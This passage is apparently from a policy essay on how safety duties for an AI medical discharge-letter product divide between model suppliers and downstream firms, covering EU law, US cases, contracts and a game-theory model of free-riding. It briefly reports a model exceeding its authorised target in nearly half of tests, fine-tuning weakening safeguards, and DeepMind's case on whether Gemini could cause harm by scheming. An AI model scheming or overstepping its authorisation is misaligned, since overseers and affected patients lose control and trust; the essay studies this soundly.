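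Some researchers want the safety case to change as evidence comes in. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, argue that updates outside the system owner's control invalidate static evidence, and describe work on dynamic safety cases that link each claim to live measurements. The discharge-letter firm might record how often doctors correct the drug section, and treat the claim about drugs as unsupported if the rate rises above a limit. This would be an improvement on a safety case that nobody reads between audits.

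Live measurements work best for common errors. At 330 letters a day, an error that rises from 1 letter in 100 to 2 in 100 goes from about 23 a week to 46, and the firm should notice quickly if doctors report it. An error that rises from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000 goes from about one a month to two, and the firm could need most of a year to distinguish that increase from chance. The supplier might have replaced the model twice by then. The measurements would also miss some errors entirely, because a doctor who overlooks an omission doesn't correct it.

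### Freezing the model

The firm has the most control if it downloads a model with published weights and runs its own copy. It can verify the file with a checksum, keep the surrounding software fixed and ignore the supplier's timetable. If it changed models once a year instead of every quarter, it could spread 30,000 test letters over the year, at about 82 a day. It could also keep the old model indefinitely for comparison.

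The firm would then have to run the computers itself and might have to settle for a weaker model. A frozen model also keeps its faults. If GPT-5.6 Sol were frozen, for instance, it would still exceed its authorised target in nearly half of OpenAI's tests.

The firm also cannot prevent changes at the hospital. Doctors start prescribing drugs that did not exist when the supplier trained the model, and a new records system may put the test results in a different place. The firm should therefore repeat its regression tests on recent records every few months, even if its model has not changed.

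## Where do current laws and contracts place the duties?

A firm that knows which evidence it needs may still have no right to get it from its supplier. The European Union has detailed rules on this, which would apply to the discharge-letter firm if it sold to hospitals there. The EU's AI Act sets out what companies must do before and after they put an AI product on sale, and its new Product Liability Directive covers who must pay when a product injures somebody. American law comes mostly from a few unfinished court cases. Contracts can then move much of the cost from one company to another.

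### What a model's supplier must tell its customers

Under the AI Act, the supplier of a general-purpose model (the Act's term is "provider") must keep two sets of documents. According to the European Commission's *Article 53* page, one set covers how the supplier trained and tested the model, including evaluation results, and regulators can ask to see it. The other set is for firms that intend to build the model into their own systems, and it must give them a good understanding of what the model can and cannot do.

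The European Commission's *Annex XII* lists the minimum contents of the second set. The supplier must state which tasks the model is for, what kinds of system it can go into, which uses are acceptable, and when it was released. It must also give the number of parameters, the licence, the maximum size of inputs and outputs, and the type and origin of the training and testing data. Test results, failure rates and known faults are not on the list. A supplier could provide everything required without the discharge-letter firm learning whether anyone had tried the model on medical text.

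So a regulator can read the evaluation results, but the firm that needs them for its safety case may not get them. The firm could argue that it needs the results to have a good understanding of the model's limitations. The supplier could reply that the Act protects its trade secrets, and nobody knows yet which side would win.

The firm's position is better if the supplier has signed the Code of Practice, a voluntary rulebook that suppliers can follow to show that they comply with the Act. Most suppliers of the most advanced models have signed it, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. The relevant part of the Code, reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Transparency Chapter* page, normally requires the supplier to meet a downstream firm's request for more information within 14 days if the firm needs it to understand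 the model's limitations and comply with the Act. The supplier can still protect trade secrets.

Signatories must also update the documents for each new version of a model and keep the old documents until 10 years after the model went on sale. This fits prediction 5, that evidence applies only to the version it came from. But signatories don't have to keep the old model running, and the firm needs it if it wants to compare letters.

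Since July 2026 downstream firms have been able to complain to the European Commission about a supplier that breaks these rules. The Commission promises confidentiality but does not accept anonymous complaints (*Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models*, 2026). The channel gives small firms some of the bargaining power they lack on their own. However, the Commission can enforce only what the Act requires, and a firm with a single supplier may be reluctant to report that supplier.

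Suppliers of free and open-source models with public weights don't have to produce either set of documents, unless the model is officially classed as posing systemic risk. A firm that downloads an exempt model so that nobody can change it without the firm's knowledge gets the most control over the version but the weakest right to information about it.

Article 53 requires a mass-market supplier to describe its product, but the supplier doesn't have to argue that the product is safe for anything. The duty to describe goes beyond prediction 2, which is only that such a supplier owes no safety case for a particular use.

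### High-risk systems

The AI Act's heaviest duties concern "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide whom to hire or which emergency patients to treat first. The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 amendment, postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act and to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain products already covered by EU safety law, such as lifts.

The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks throughout its life, document its tests and show that it meets the Act's requirements before selling it. A hospital that uses the system is a "deployer" and has lighter duties, such as following the instructions and assigning competent people to oversee it. This division fits prediction 1, that the firm assembling the finished system owns its safety case.

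Drafting discharge letters is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses. The product would probably still be high-risk if it counted as a medical device that an outside body had to assess. If not, the Act would not require the firm to show that the letters were accurate.

A company can also become the provider of somebody else's system. The European Commission's *Article 25* page, which includes the 2026 amendments, lists three ways this can happen: the company puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or gives an ordinary system a new purpose that makes it high-risk. If a hospital started using the discharge-letter product to decide which emergency patients to see first, the hospital would become the provider, and the firm would stop being the provider of that particular system. This is close to the strong form of prediction 4, in which whoever alters a component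 takes over all the duties for it.

The original provider must help the new one. The 2026 amendments state that this includes, where relevant, handing over technical documentation, explaining the system's known limitations and "failure modes", and giving access for testing. An aircraft integrator gets much the same help from the developer of a reusable component. But the original provider owes none of this if it has clearly specified, as it can in its terms of service, that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one.

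Article 25(4) is the most useful rule for a firm whose product is high-risk from the start. It requires the firm and the supplier of its model to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that the firm needs to comply fully with the Act. Under this rule, a firm could reasonably ask for test results, fault lists and warnings of updates. But the Act leaves the details to negotiation, and the supplier will have thousands of other customers. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, may publish template contract terms, but nobody has to use them.

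The written agreement also suits models that anyone can download poorly. Article 25(4) exempts free and open-source components, but not general-purpose models. Read literally, it requires a company that publishes its model's weights to have an agreement with every firm that builds a high-risk system on them, including firms it has never heard of. Another problem is that supply chains are often far more complex and dynamic than the roles defined in the Act, according to CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026), a think-tank report. For example, the discharge-letter firm might run one company's model on a second company's computers and use a third company's model to check the output.

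### Does anybody have to write a safety case?

The AI Act does not require a safety case. The technical documentation for a high-risk system comes fairly close, because it includes risk management and test results that could serve as evidence in one. But a firm could fill in every section without arguing that the evidence shows the system is acceptably safe, which is the fault Kelly found in many documents called safety cases.

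Article 55 places extra duties on suppliers of models with systemic risk. They must evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and reduce any systemic risks they find. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part of the Code of Practice that explains how. The supplier sets and justifies criteria for acceptable risk, then assesses the model against them before release. If the risk is too high, it adds safeguards and assesses the model again. BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains that the supplier must also send the AI Office a report on this process before the model goes on the market. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, adds that the process also applies before a significant update.

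Such a report has most of the parts of a safety case for the model: a claim about acceptable risk, criteria and evidence. It is unlikely to help the discharge-letter firm much, because it concerns dangers such as attacks on critical infrastructure. A supplier could write an excellent report without checking whether its model leaves blood thinners out of letters. The report also goes to the regulator, not to customers. Few suppliers have to write one, as the experts who led the drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have these duties.

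### When a letter injures a patient

Suppose a discharge letter leaves out a blood thinner, the doctor signs it, and the patient stops taking the drug and has a stroke. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), would determine which companies must compensate the patient. The patient would have to prove that a defective product caused the injury, but not that anyone was careless. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires.

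The Directive explicitly counts software as a product. DataGuidance's *EU* (2024) notes that the Directive's recitals treat the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer. The discharge-letter firm would therefore be liable for its product, including any defect in the model inside it. The model's supplier would also be liable if a defect in the model made the product defective. The patient could then claim the full amount from either company.

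This supports prediction 1, because the firm cannot avoid liability by blaming a component. It is harder to reconcile with prediction 2. A mass-market supplier doesn't have to argue in advance that its model is safe for discharge letters, but it may have to pay for the harm if the model isn't.

The supplier escapes liability if it proves that the defect came from the design of the firm's product or from the firm's instructions. This gives the supplier a financial reason to publish assumptions of use. If it had warned customers not to rely on the model to list a patient's drugs, it could argue that the firm ignored the warning and so designed its product badly. A blanket warning against all medical uses would probably help less if the supplier also advertised to hospitals, because courts must consider how a product is presented and its reasonably foreseeable uses.

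Under Article 13, a third party's mistake does not reduce a manufacturer's liability to the injured person, so the firm owes the patient just as much even if a doctor should have caught the omission. The firm might still recover some of the money from the hospital under national law.

The Directive also has separate rules for secrecy and inscrutability. If the patient's claim is plausible, the court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence, and it will presume that the product is defective if the company refuses. This helps when the company knows the answer and won't share it. When nobody can explain what the model did, the patient may face "excessive difficulties" in proving the claim because of its technical complexity. If so, and if the patient can still show that a defect is likely, the court must presume one, so the companies that sold the model bear the risk of not understanding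 it.

Companies can rebut these presumptions, and a good safety case would help them do so. The firm could show the court its blind comparisons of letters and its trial with planted errors. But a court could also order the firm to disclose test results showing that it knew about the omissions and sold the product anyway. A court will also presume a defect if the product does not meet a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm the claimant suffered. Once the AI Act's high-risk duties apply, a firm that neglects them could therefore be easier to sue.

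Two defences could still defeat the patient's claim. First, a manufacturer is not liable if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. A supplier might argue that nobody can predict which letters a language model will get wrong. The patient could reply that nobody needed to, because a few hundred test records that included blood thinners would have revealed the problem. Second, the Directive's recitals exclude information, such as the content of an e-book, from the definition of a product. The companies could argue that a letter is also just information. This argument seems weak when the software's whole purpose is to write the letter correctly, but courts have yet to rule on it.

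The Directive covers injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property and data. It does not cover unfair treatment or most purely financial losses. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive but withdrew it. In Jahangir (2026), *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, a member of the European Parliament discusses the gaps the withdrawal left and how hard it is to assign responsibility along the supply chain. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that lawmakers disagree about bringing such rules back.

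### Updates and fine-tuning under the Directive

A manufacturer can normally avoid liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the product went on sale. This defence fails if the cause was a software update within the manufacturer's control, or the lack of an update needed for safety. A manufacturer has control if it can supply updates itself, or if it authorises or consents to updates supplied by someone else.

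If the discharge-letter firm signed terms that let the supplier change the model at any time, a court could treat every change as one the firm agreed to. The firm would then have to compensate patients harmed by a defect introduced by an update it never noticed. It could reduce this risk by pinning the model version, though it couldn't ignore updates. A product is not defective merely because a better version exists, but a firm that knowingly keeps a version with a dangerous fault could be liable for failing to replace it.

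The Directive's rule on alterations nearly matches the modest version of prediction 4. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then sells it, becomes its manufacturer. But the modifier is not liable for a defect in a part that the modification didn't affect. An integrator who rewrote 50 lines of an operating system could use this exemption for the rest of the code. A firm that fine-tunes a language model would struggle to use the exemption, because it cannot identify a part of the model that the fine-tuning didn't affect.

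It is also unclear whether fine-tuning through a supplier's own service takes place outside the supplier's control. The supplier offers the service, runs the training and consents to the result. A court could still hold the supplier liable for the fine-tuned model as a component, alongside the firm that chose the training data. That would be reasonable, since the supplier decides how closely its customers can monitor their own fine-tuning.

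### When the Directive takes effect

The new rules cover only products that first go on sale in the EU, or first come into commercial use there, after 8 December 2026. The original text gave the date as 9 December, which the EU corrected in May 2026. A product that goes on sale earlier remains under the 1985 directive, but according to the recitals, a product substantially changed by an update counts as newly on the market from the time of that update. If the discharge-letter firm started selling in November 2026 and switched to a very different model in March 2027, the new rules could apply from March.

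Each member state also has to pass its own law, and many are late. *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a survey by the law firm Reed Smith from late summer 2026, counted three countries that had finished: Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania. Twelve had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and the survey found no public movement in the other five, including Spain and Greece. Germany's parliament passed its law in October, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). Januschewsky complains in *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026) that Austria's government had not put a bill before parliament by 4 December. In countries that miss the deadline, a patient normally cannot rely on the Directive against a private company and has to use the old national rules.

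The national laws also differ a little. Finland's draft leaves out the defence that nobody could have discovered the defect, while Germany keeps it. A supplier whose model fails because of an undiscoverable defect could therefore be liable in Finland but not in Germany.

Patients generally have 10 years from when a product goes on sale to start a claim. The Code's 10 years run from the model's release, which is usually earlier than the product's, so the discharge-letter firm should keep its own copies of the supplier's documents for at least 10 years after the product goes on sale.

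### American courts and states

American courts have traditionally held the maker of a component liable if the component itself was defective, or if the maker substantially participated in integrating it into a product and the integration made the product defective. The reasoning resembles that of prediction 2, because a company that helps to design the product knows how its part will be used, unlike a company that only sells a standard part.

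In 2025 a federal judge in Florida applied this rule to an AI model. A mother had sued Google and the developer of the Character.AI app after her teenage son, who used the app's chatbots, died by suicide. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* (Goldman, 2025) lists the allegations that persuaded the judge to let the claim against Google continue, including that Google invented and first built the underlying model, gave the developer access to its cloud infrastructure, and substantially participated in integrating its models into the app. According to Futurism, Google said that it "did not create, design, or manage" the app or any part of it.

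At that stage, the judge had to assume that the allegations were true. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether they were. Even if the allegations had been proved, the ruling would have little bearing on an ordinary supplier that sells access to its model over a network and never speaks to the customer. The discharge-letter firm's supplier would be in a weaker position if it sent engineers to help fine-tune the model on hospital letters.

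The judge in that case rejected the argument that software can never be a product, as Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026) explains. Other companies are still making that argument. In three lawsuits over a mass shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI has told a federal court that ChatGPT isn't a product, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*.

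Cases about what chatbots tell people are even less help in dividing duties between companies. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that a judge refused to dismiss a case against Google about false statements by its AI. But Google both trained that AI and offered it to the public, so the judge did not have to choose between a supplier and a downstream firm. In the best-known decision against a deployer, a British Columbia tribunal in 2024 made Air Canada compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

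Some states have put this division into law. Colorado's 2024 law on high-risk AI, as first passed, required developers to tell deployers about a system's intended uses and known limitations, and required deployers to assess the effects of their own use. This resembles the predicted split between a supplier and an assembler, although the law was about discrimination, not physical safety. Legislators postponed it in 2025 before it took effect, so it is better evidence of how they wanted to divide the duties than of how well the division works. A 2025 California law bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a lawsuit by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The court still decides how much each company contributed to the harm.

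At the federal level there are only voluntary commitments. Reuters reports that six large companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have agreed under the White House accord of September 2026 to hire outside auditors by the end of December. The audits cover the companies' internal controls. They could reduce some of the secrecy if customers were allowed to read the findings, but they won't measure how the discharge-letter firm's product performs.

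### What the contracts take back

Suppliers' standard contracts place most of the risk on the customer. In 2025 the commercial terms of OpenAI and Anthropic limited each company's liability, in most cases, to what the customer had paid over the previous 12 months. Neither company promised that its models' answers would be accurate, and both left customers to check whether the answers suited their purpose. Both agreed to defend paying customers against claims that the service had infringed copyright or other intellectual property, but not against claims by injured patients. Suppliers often revise these terms and negotiate with large customers, so a firm needs to check the version it is signing.

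Licences for packaged software have had terms much like those of AI suppliers for decades. The vendor typically promises little more than that the program will roughly match its manual, and limits damages to about the price. Protection against copyright claims is also common in business software, although AI suppliers have extended it to what their models write. Suppliers are evidently willing to accept a risk when they can judge it themselves and customers won't buy without the protection. They can judge the copyright risk because they know what they trained the model on, but they don't know what a hospital will do with it.

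Some terms also prohibit particular uses. In 2025 Google's terms for its Gemini programming interface barred customers from using it in clinical practice, or in any way that needed approval from a medical device regulator. The discharge-letter firm would have needed a different contract or supplier. Older software licences had similar clauses. Sun's Java licence, for example, warned that the program was not designed for use in nuclear facilities.

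A prohibition like this is much less informative than an assumption of use, though the two look similar. A component's safety manual gives the condition the customer must meet and the reason for it, so that an engineer can find a way to meet it, whereas a prohibited-use clause only rules out the use. The clause may still help the supplier under EU law, both as a defence after an injury and as the statement that excuses the supplier from helping a firm that turns the supplier's system into a high-risk one.

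Under Article 15 of the Product Liability Directive, no contract can limit what a company owes to an injured person. Contracts still affect how the companies divide the damages between them. Suppose the discharge-letter firm pays its supplier €40,000 a year, the contract caps the supplier's liability at one year's fees, and a court awards a patient €600,000 for a stroke caused entirely by a defect in the model. If the patient claims from the firm, and national law lets the supplier rely on the cap, the firm can recover only €40,000 and loses the other €560,000. If the patient claims from the supplier instead, the firm might pay nothing.

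The Directive's one rule about such arrangements protects small suppliers. A manufacturer that has agreed not to seek compensation from a small maker of a software component must keep to that agreement. Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington, notes that Germany's and Slovakia's drafts omitted the rule, and that Germany thought ordinary contract law made it unnecessary. The rule does not help the discharge-letter firm, which is small and has a huge supplier. Nothing in the Directive stops that supplier from making the firm give up its claims.

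Reed Smith advises companies to check whether their contracts assign responsibility for safety updates and give them the information they would need to defend a lawsuit. Both are worth checking, but a firm that can get only one concession should probably ask for the information, because a list of known faults might prevent a patient's stroke, while a higher liability cap would only help pay for it.

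The table compares current law and contracts with the five predictions.

| Duty | Who has it now | Who should have it, on the predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Show that the finished product is safe | In the EU, the provider of a high-risk system, without having to write a safety case. The AI Act gives nobody this duty for most other systems | The downstream firm |
| Describe the model's abilities and limits | In the EU, the supplier, except for many open-source models | The supplier, if it is the only one who knows them |
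| Show that the model is safe for one particular use | Nobody, unless a contract requires it | The downstream firm |
| Get more evidence for a critical use | The downstream firm. In the EU it must have a written agreement with the supplier if its system is high-risk | The downstream firm |
| Answer for a fine-tuned model | Under the AI Act, rarely the firm that fine-tuned it, because of the one-third compute threshold. Under the Directive, that firm and possibly the supplier | The firm that fine-tuned it, for what it changed |
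| Answer for an update | Under the Directive, the downstream firm if it controlled or consented to the update, and the supplier if the updated model was defective | The downstream firm, once the supplier has told it about the change |
| Compensate an injured patient | In the EU, the downstream firm, and the supplier too if the model was defective. In the US, usually the firm, and the supplier if its model was defective or it helped to integrate it | Whichever company could most easily have found the fault |

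## What happens to safety effort when rules bind only one firm?

Prediction 1 is that the firm that assembles the finished system owns its safety case. A regulator who accepts this might write rules only for downstream firms, and not for the suppliers of general-purpose models. But suppliers would adjust to such rules. If the discharge-letter firm must bring its product up to a set standard regardless of what its supplier does, the supplier can spend less on safety and leave the firm to make up the difference, which economists call free-riding.

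Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, use game theory to study how free-riding would affect the finished product. They find that a weak standard for the downstream firm alone can make the product less safe than it would be with no standard. They also find that well-chosen standards for both firms can improve safety and raise both firms' profits.

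### How the game works

The players are a supplier and a downstream firm, and they move in a fixed order:

1. The regulator announces a minimum level of safety for the supplier, the downstream firm or both, with strict penalties for missing it.
2. The supplier decides how much performance and safety to build into its model.
3. The downstream firm adapts the model and can add more of either.
4. The firms sell the product and split the revenue in agreed shares.

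Either firm can refuse to take part, in which case there is no product and both earn nothing. The supplier moves first and can predict how the downstream firm will respond.

In the simplest version, the firms choose only a level of safety. If the supplier takes the model to level *a* and the downstream firm takes the product to level *b*, their profits are:

supplier's profit = δ*rb* − *c*₀*a*²

downstream firm's profit = (1 − δ)*rb* − *c*₁(*b* − *a*)²

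Here *r* is the revenue from each unit of safety, δ is the supplier's share of that revenue, and *c*₀ and *c*₁ determine how much safety costs each firm. Because the improvements are squared, doubling one quadruples its cost.

### A harmless-looking standard

Suppose *r*, *c*₀ and *c*₁ are all 1, and the supplier and the downstream firm split the revenue equally. Without any rule, each firm raises safety by 0.25 and stops, because any further improvement would cost it more than its half of the extra revenue. The product's safety reaches 0.5, and each firm earns 0.25 − 0.0625 = 0.1875.

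Now suppose the regulator requires the downstream firm to bring the product's safety to at least 0.4, which is below its current level of 0.5. The supplier can now invest nothing and leave all the work to the downstream firm. That work costs the downstream firm 0.16 of its 0.20 share of the revenue, but it goes ahead because a profit of 0.04 is better than none. The supplier keeps its full 0.20 share, which is more than its old profit of 0.1875. Both firms have obeyed the rule, but the product is a fifth less safe than before.

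The table compares this with other standards. Laufer and colleagues work out the first and last rows, and the other rows come from applying their equations to different standards.

| Standard | Supplier's safety level | Finished product | Supplier's profit | Downstream firm's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Downstream firm must reach 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
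| Downstream firm must reach 1 | 0.29 | 1 | 0.41 | 0 |
| Supplier must reach 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.13 | 0.31 |
| Supplier must reach 0.5 and downstream firm 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

In this example, a standard for the downstream firm backfires only if it is between 0.375 and 0.5. Below 0.375, the supplier would lose more in revenue than it saved, so nothing changes. Above 0.5, the rule makes the product safer. A standard for the supplier alone never backfires in the game. The title of Yildirim's news report on the study in the journal *PNAS*, *Weak AI Regulation Is Worse Than No Regulation, Researchers Claim* (2026), is therefore too sweeping.

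A demanding standard for the downstream firm alone does work, but at that firm's expense. In the third row, the supplier does just enough to stop the downstream firm from giving up and more than doubles its own profit. A large supplier could therefore have a selfish reason to support strict rules for its customers.

Letting the firms renegotiate their revenue shares may not solve the problem. In one example, Laufer and colleagues set a standard of 0.49 and let the firms choose the split that maximises their combined profit. The supplier gets about 88% of the revenue, and safety still falls to 0.49. The drop is small only because the standard was so close to 0.5.

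### Why two standards can help both firms

Without a rule, each firm pays the full cost of its improvements but gets only half of the revenue they bring in, so both firms do too little. Both would earn more if they each did more, but the downstream firm moves last and would gain by breaking a promise to do so, and the supplier knows this. Standards for both firms make such promises credible. In the last row of the table, safety doubles and each firm's profit rises by a third.

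The standards don't have to be exactly right for both firms to do better than they would without a rule. With the same costs, both still gain if the standards are 0.7 for the supplier and 1.4 for the downstream firm. At 1 and 2, neither makes any profit, and if the regulator requires more, there is no product.

In the full version, the firms also choose a level of performance. Reaching performance *p* and safety *s* from nothing costs:

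*Ap*² + 2*Bps* + *Cs*²

*B* is positive if work on either performance or safety makes the other more expensive, and negative if it makes the other cheaper. Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak standard for the downstream firm backfires whenever *B* is low enough that both firms would invest in both performance and safety without a rule. Their proof that two standards can benefit both firms also assumes that *B* is not too far below zero. If safety work makes performance much cheaper, firms already profit from doing both, and a rule may add nothing to their profits.

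### How much would a real supplier cut?

In Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, Laufer stresses that the game does not measure any existing law or show whether regulators should use audits, liability or taxes. Laufer's example is a company that summarises doctors' clinical notes, which is close to the discharge-letter product. Several of the game's assumptions fit such a company poorly.

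The supplier in the numerical example has only one customer. An actual supplier has thousands, and a rule for hospital software affects few of them. Suppose hospital products bring in 1% of the supplier's revenue, and each downstream firm's costs and revenue are proportional to the size of its market. By the same equations, the supplier would cut its safety level only from 0.25 to 0.2475, and only if the hospital standard were between 0.49875 and 0.5. Free-riding is therefore a weak objection to a rule for discharge letters, but a much stronger one to a policy of regulating every use of AI and no suppliers.

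The game also has only one supplier. In the example with a standard of 0.4, the downstream firm earns 0.04 if its supplier invests nothing, but it would earn 0.19 with a rival's model at 0.25. The firm would switch if it could, so competition might prevent free-riding. But the firm would need to know which model was safer, and suppliers' published documents often don't show this.

Another assumption is that either firm can supply the missing safety. This is roughly true of drug doses, which the discharge-letter firm can check against the prescribing record, but less true of a weakness that comes from the training data. If only the supplier can fix a weakness, neglecting it leaves the product below the standard and impossible to sell, so the supplier cannot free-ride. But the supplier may free-ride if the downstream firm can do the safety work, even at a high cost. If that work costs the downstream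 firm ten times as much as in the example, a standard of 0.2 still leads the supplier to cut its safety level from 0.25 to 0.1, and the finished product's safety falls from 0.275 to 0.2.

Customers in the game pay more for a safer product, but hospitals may not, because a missing blood thinner is hard to notice in a demonstration. If safety brought in no revenue, neither firm would invest in it without a rule. Laufer and colleagues note that a rule cannot backfire if the market was providing no safety to begin with, so even a weak rule could only help in that case.

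The medical software standard IEC 62304 places all the duties on device makers, the arrangement that can lead to free-riding in the game. Yet operating system vendors publish lists of known faults, presumably because their office customers want them and the medical device market is too small to change that. British defence suppliers depend much more on the regulated customer. Hawkins and Kelly describe them providing thin evidence, which looks more like free-riding, although disagreement over what counted as good evidence may partly explain it. Neither case includes measurements of suppliers' efforts before and after a rule.

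### When the downstream firm removes the safety

In the game, the downstream firm can only make the model safer. Williams and colleagues worry that a firm will instead weaken the supplier's safeguards, deliberately or by accident, as experiments on fine-tuning have shown can happen. It might also make the model more capable, and so more useful to someone planning a cyberattack.

Williams and colleagues cite an analysis of techniques for improving a finished model, such as connecting it to tools or fine-tuning it. Most of these techniques raised test scores more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. The EU's one-third compute threshold would miss nearly all of these improvements. However, Williams and colleagues found verifiable cases of harm from modified models "surprisingly scarce", possibly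 because it is hard to prove that a modification caused the harm.

Regulating the firms that modify models is difficult because there are so many of them. Over 1,000 organisations used Microsoft's service for accessing and modifying OpenAI's models in early 2023, and over 18,000 did by the end of that year. The firms range from one-person projects to multinationals, so paperwork that a multinational would hardly notice could put a one-person project out of business. Williams and colleagues also think that if many more firms had to write safety cases, there might not be enough experts to write them or regulators to read them. English hospitals already have too few clinical safety officers for the products they use.

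They consider three options, which a government could combine.

| Option | What it could include | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulate downstream firms | Registration, tests of the modified model, incident reports | The regulator can act directly against a dangerous modification | Many firms to supervise, and some can't see enough of the model to find the risks |
| Regulate suppliers | Tests of likely modifications, checks on customers, limits on fine-tuning | Few firms, mostly with ample resources | Many of the duties are impractical once a model's weights are public |
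| Add no new regulation | Voluntary guidance, clearer liability law | No burden on small firms | Firms can ignore guidance, and liability applies only after harm |

Rules could require suppliers to leave a margin, which Williams and colleagues call a "buffer", in their own safety cases. The supplier would assume that customers will make the model somewhat more capable or less well guarded, and show that it would still be acceptably safe. A downstream firm might then only have to show that its changes stayed within the margin. This would save a small firm a lot of work, but only for the risks that the supplier had considered. For example, a margin for the risk that the model helps someone build weapons would not help a firm worried that the model will miss blood thinners.

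Williams and colleagues conclude that governments should at least issue voluntary guidance, and that rules requiring suppliers to deal with the risks of modification will be necessary. They think rules for some downstream firms may also become necessary. These would apply only if the original model was already regulated and the firm either had knowingly made a significant change to its safeguards or had other reasons to think its changes could create an unacceptable risk. Such a firm would have to register and show that it had either not raised the risk too far or dealt with it.

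The discharge-letter firm would probably not have to register, since it does not intend to change the safeguards and its letters are unlikely to help a terrorist. But fine-tuning can weaken safeguards without the firm noticing, and a rule that depends on what a firm knows gives it a reason not to test for this. The second condition could close this gap if suppliers had to publish how fragile their models are, because a firm that had read such a warning could not easily claim ignorance.

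This proposal mainly concerns dangers that are present wherever the model is used, which the supplier is well placed to study. The firm would still have to show that its letters are accurate, so the proposal conflicts less with prediction 1 than it might seem to.

### The case against heavy duties on suppliers

In *Should We Regulate Frontier AI or the Sectors Using It?*, written for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, Howell (2026) argues that managing risks in the industries that use AI matters as much as managing those of the most advanced models, and that the developers of these models cannot and should not be expected to manage the risks alone. The strongest support for this view is that the firms using a model know more about its use than its supplier does. A supplier cannot decide how many omissions are tolerable in a cardiology letter, or know that one hospital's family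 doctors read only the first paragraph. Williams and colleagues, who favour rules for suppliers, accept that suppliers lack this kind of knowledge.

Heavy duties could also make models more expensive or harder to get. Suppose a medical standard cost a supplier $5 million a year to meet. Split among 500 medical customers, that would add $10,000 to each one's annual bill. If those customers together brought in only $2 million a year in profit and would not pay more, the supplier would make more money by forbidding clinical use, as Google's terms for Gemini did in 2025. In the game's crude version of this, with the costs used above, a supplier that had to reach more than about 0.68 on its own would make a loss and leave the market. Williams and colleagues also warn that suppliers might ban modifications or watch their customers too closely.

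A ban on clinical use would not necessarily make patients safer. Hospitals might go back to having tired doctors write letters from scratch, or switch to a model with public weights whose maker offers no support.

These objections apply mostly to duties that depend on how customers use the model. A duty to publish known faults, or to test how fine-tuning affects each new version, applies to the model as a whole, so the supplier cannot escape it by banning hospitals. If such a duty cost the same $5 million and the supplier had a million paying customers, it would add $5 a year to each bill. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2025) also advises policymakers to govern general-purpose AI with constraints across the whole ecosystem.

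The discharge-letter firm would still need its own standard, and the regulator should measure the products already on sale before setting it. If those products leave out something important in 1% of letters, a limit of 2% would be the kind of weak standard that can backfire. A limit of 0.5% would require an improvement and give the firm a good reason to choose a supplier that could help meet it.

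## What would a safety case for a model sold as a component contain?

A supplier that wanted hospitals' business could give the discharge-letter firm a component safety case to build into its own. Suppliers of the most advanced models don't offer these yet. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) therefore tries the nearest substitute, a safety case that Google DeepMind published in 2025 for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro.

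### The robotics company trial

The trial was a 12-week role-play in which a team of four acted for RobotCorp, an imaginary company whose robots work beside people in places such as car factories. RobotCorp's chief executive wants to speed up work on the robots' programs with a coding agent, an AI system that writes software. The agent runs on Gemini 2.5. The company already has a safety case for code that people write, so the team only had to deal with the new risks from the agent.

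DeepMind's researchers had argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims its developer did not intend. They claimed that to do so a model would need both the stealth of a very capable person and a basic awareness of its own situation, and that their tests showed Gemini did not have both. RobotCorp's team asked whether it could use this argument for the component, and found three obstacles.

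DeepMind's claim covered only use inside Google. It relied on Google's oversight of its own staff, and a customer who buys the model doesn't get Google's reviewers and procedures.

The harm threshold was also far too high for RobotCorp. DeepMind's case did not define severe harm, so outside reviewers had assumed it meant a loss of more than $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties. RobotCorp's limit was $10 million and no deaths. Even if DeepMind's argument were correct, it would not rule out an accident that killed several factory workers.

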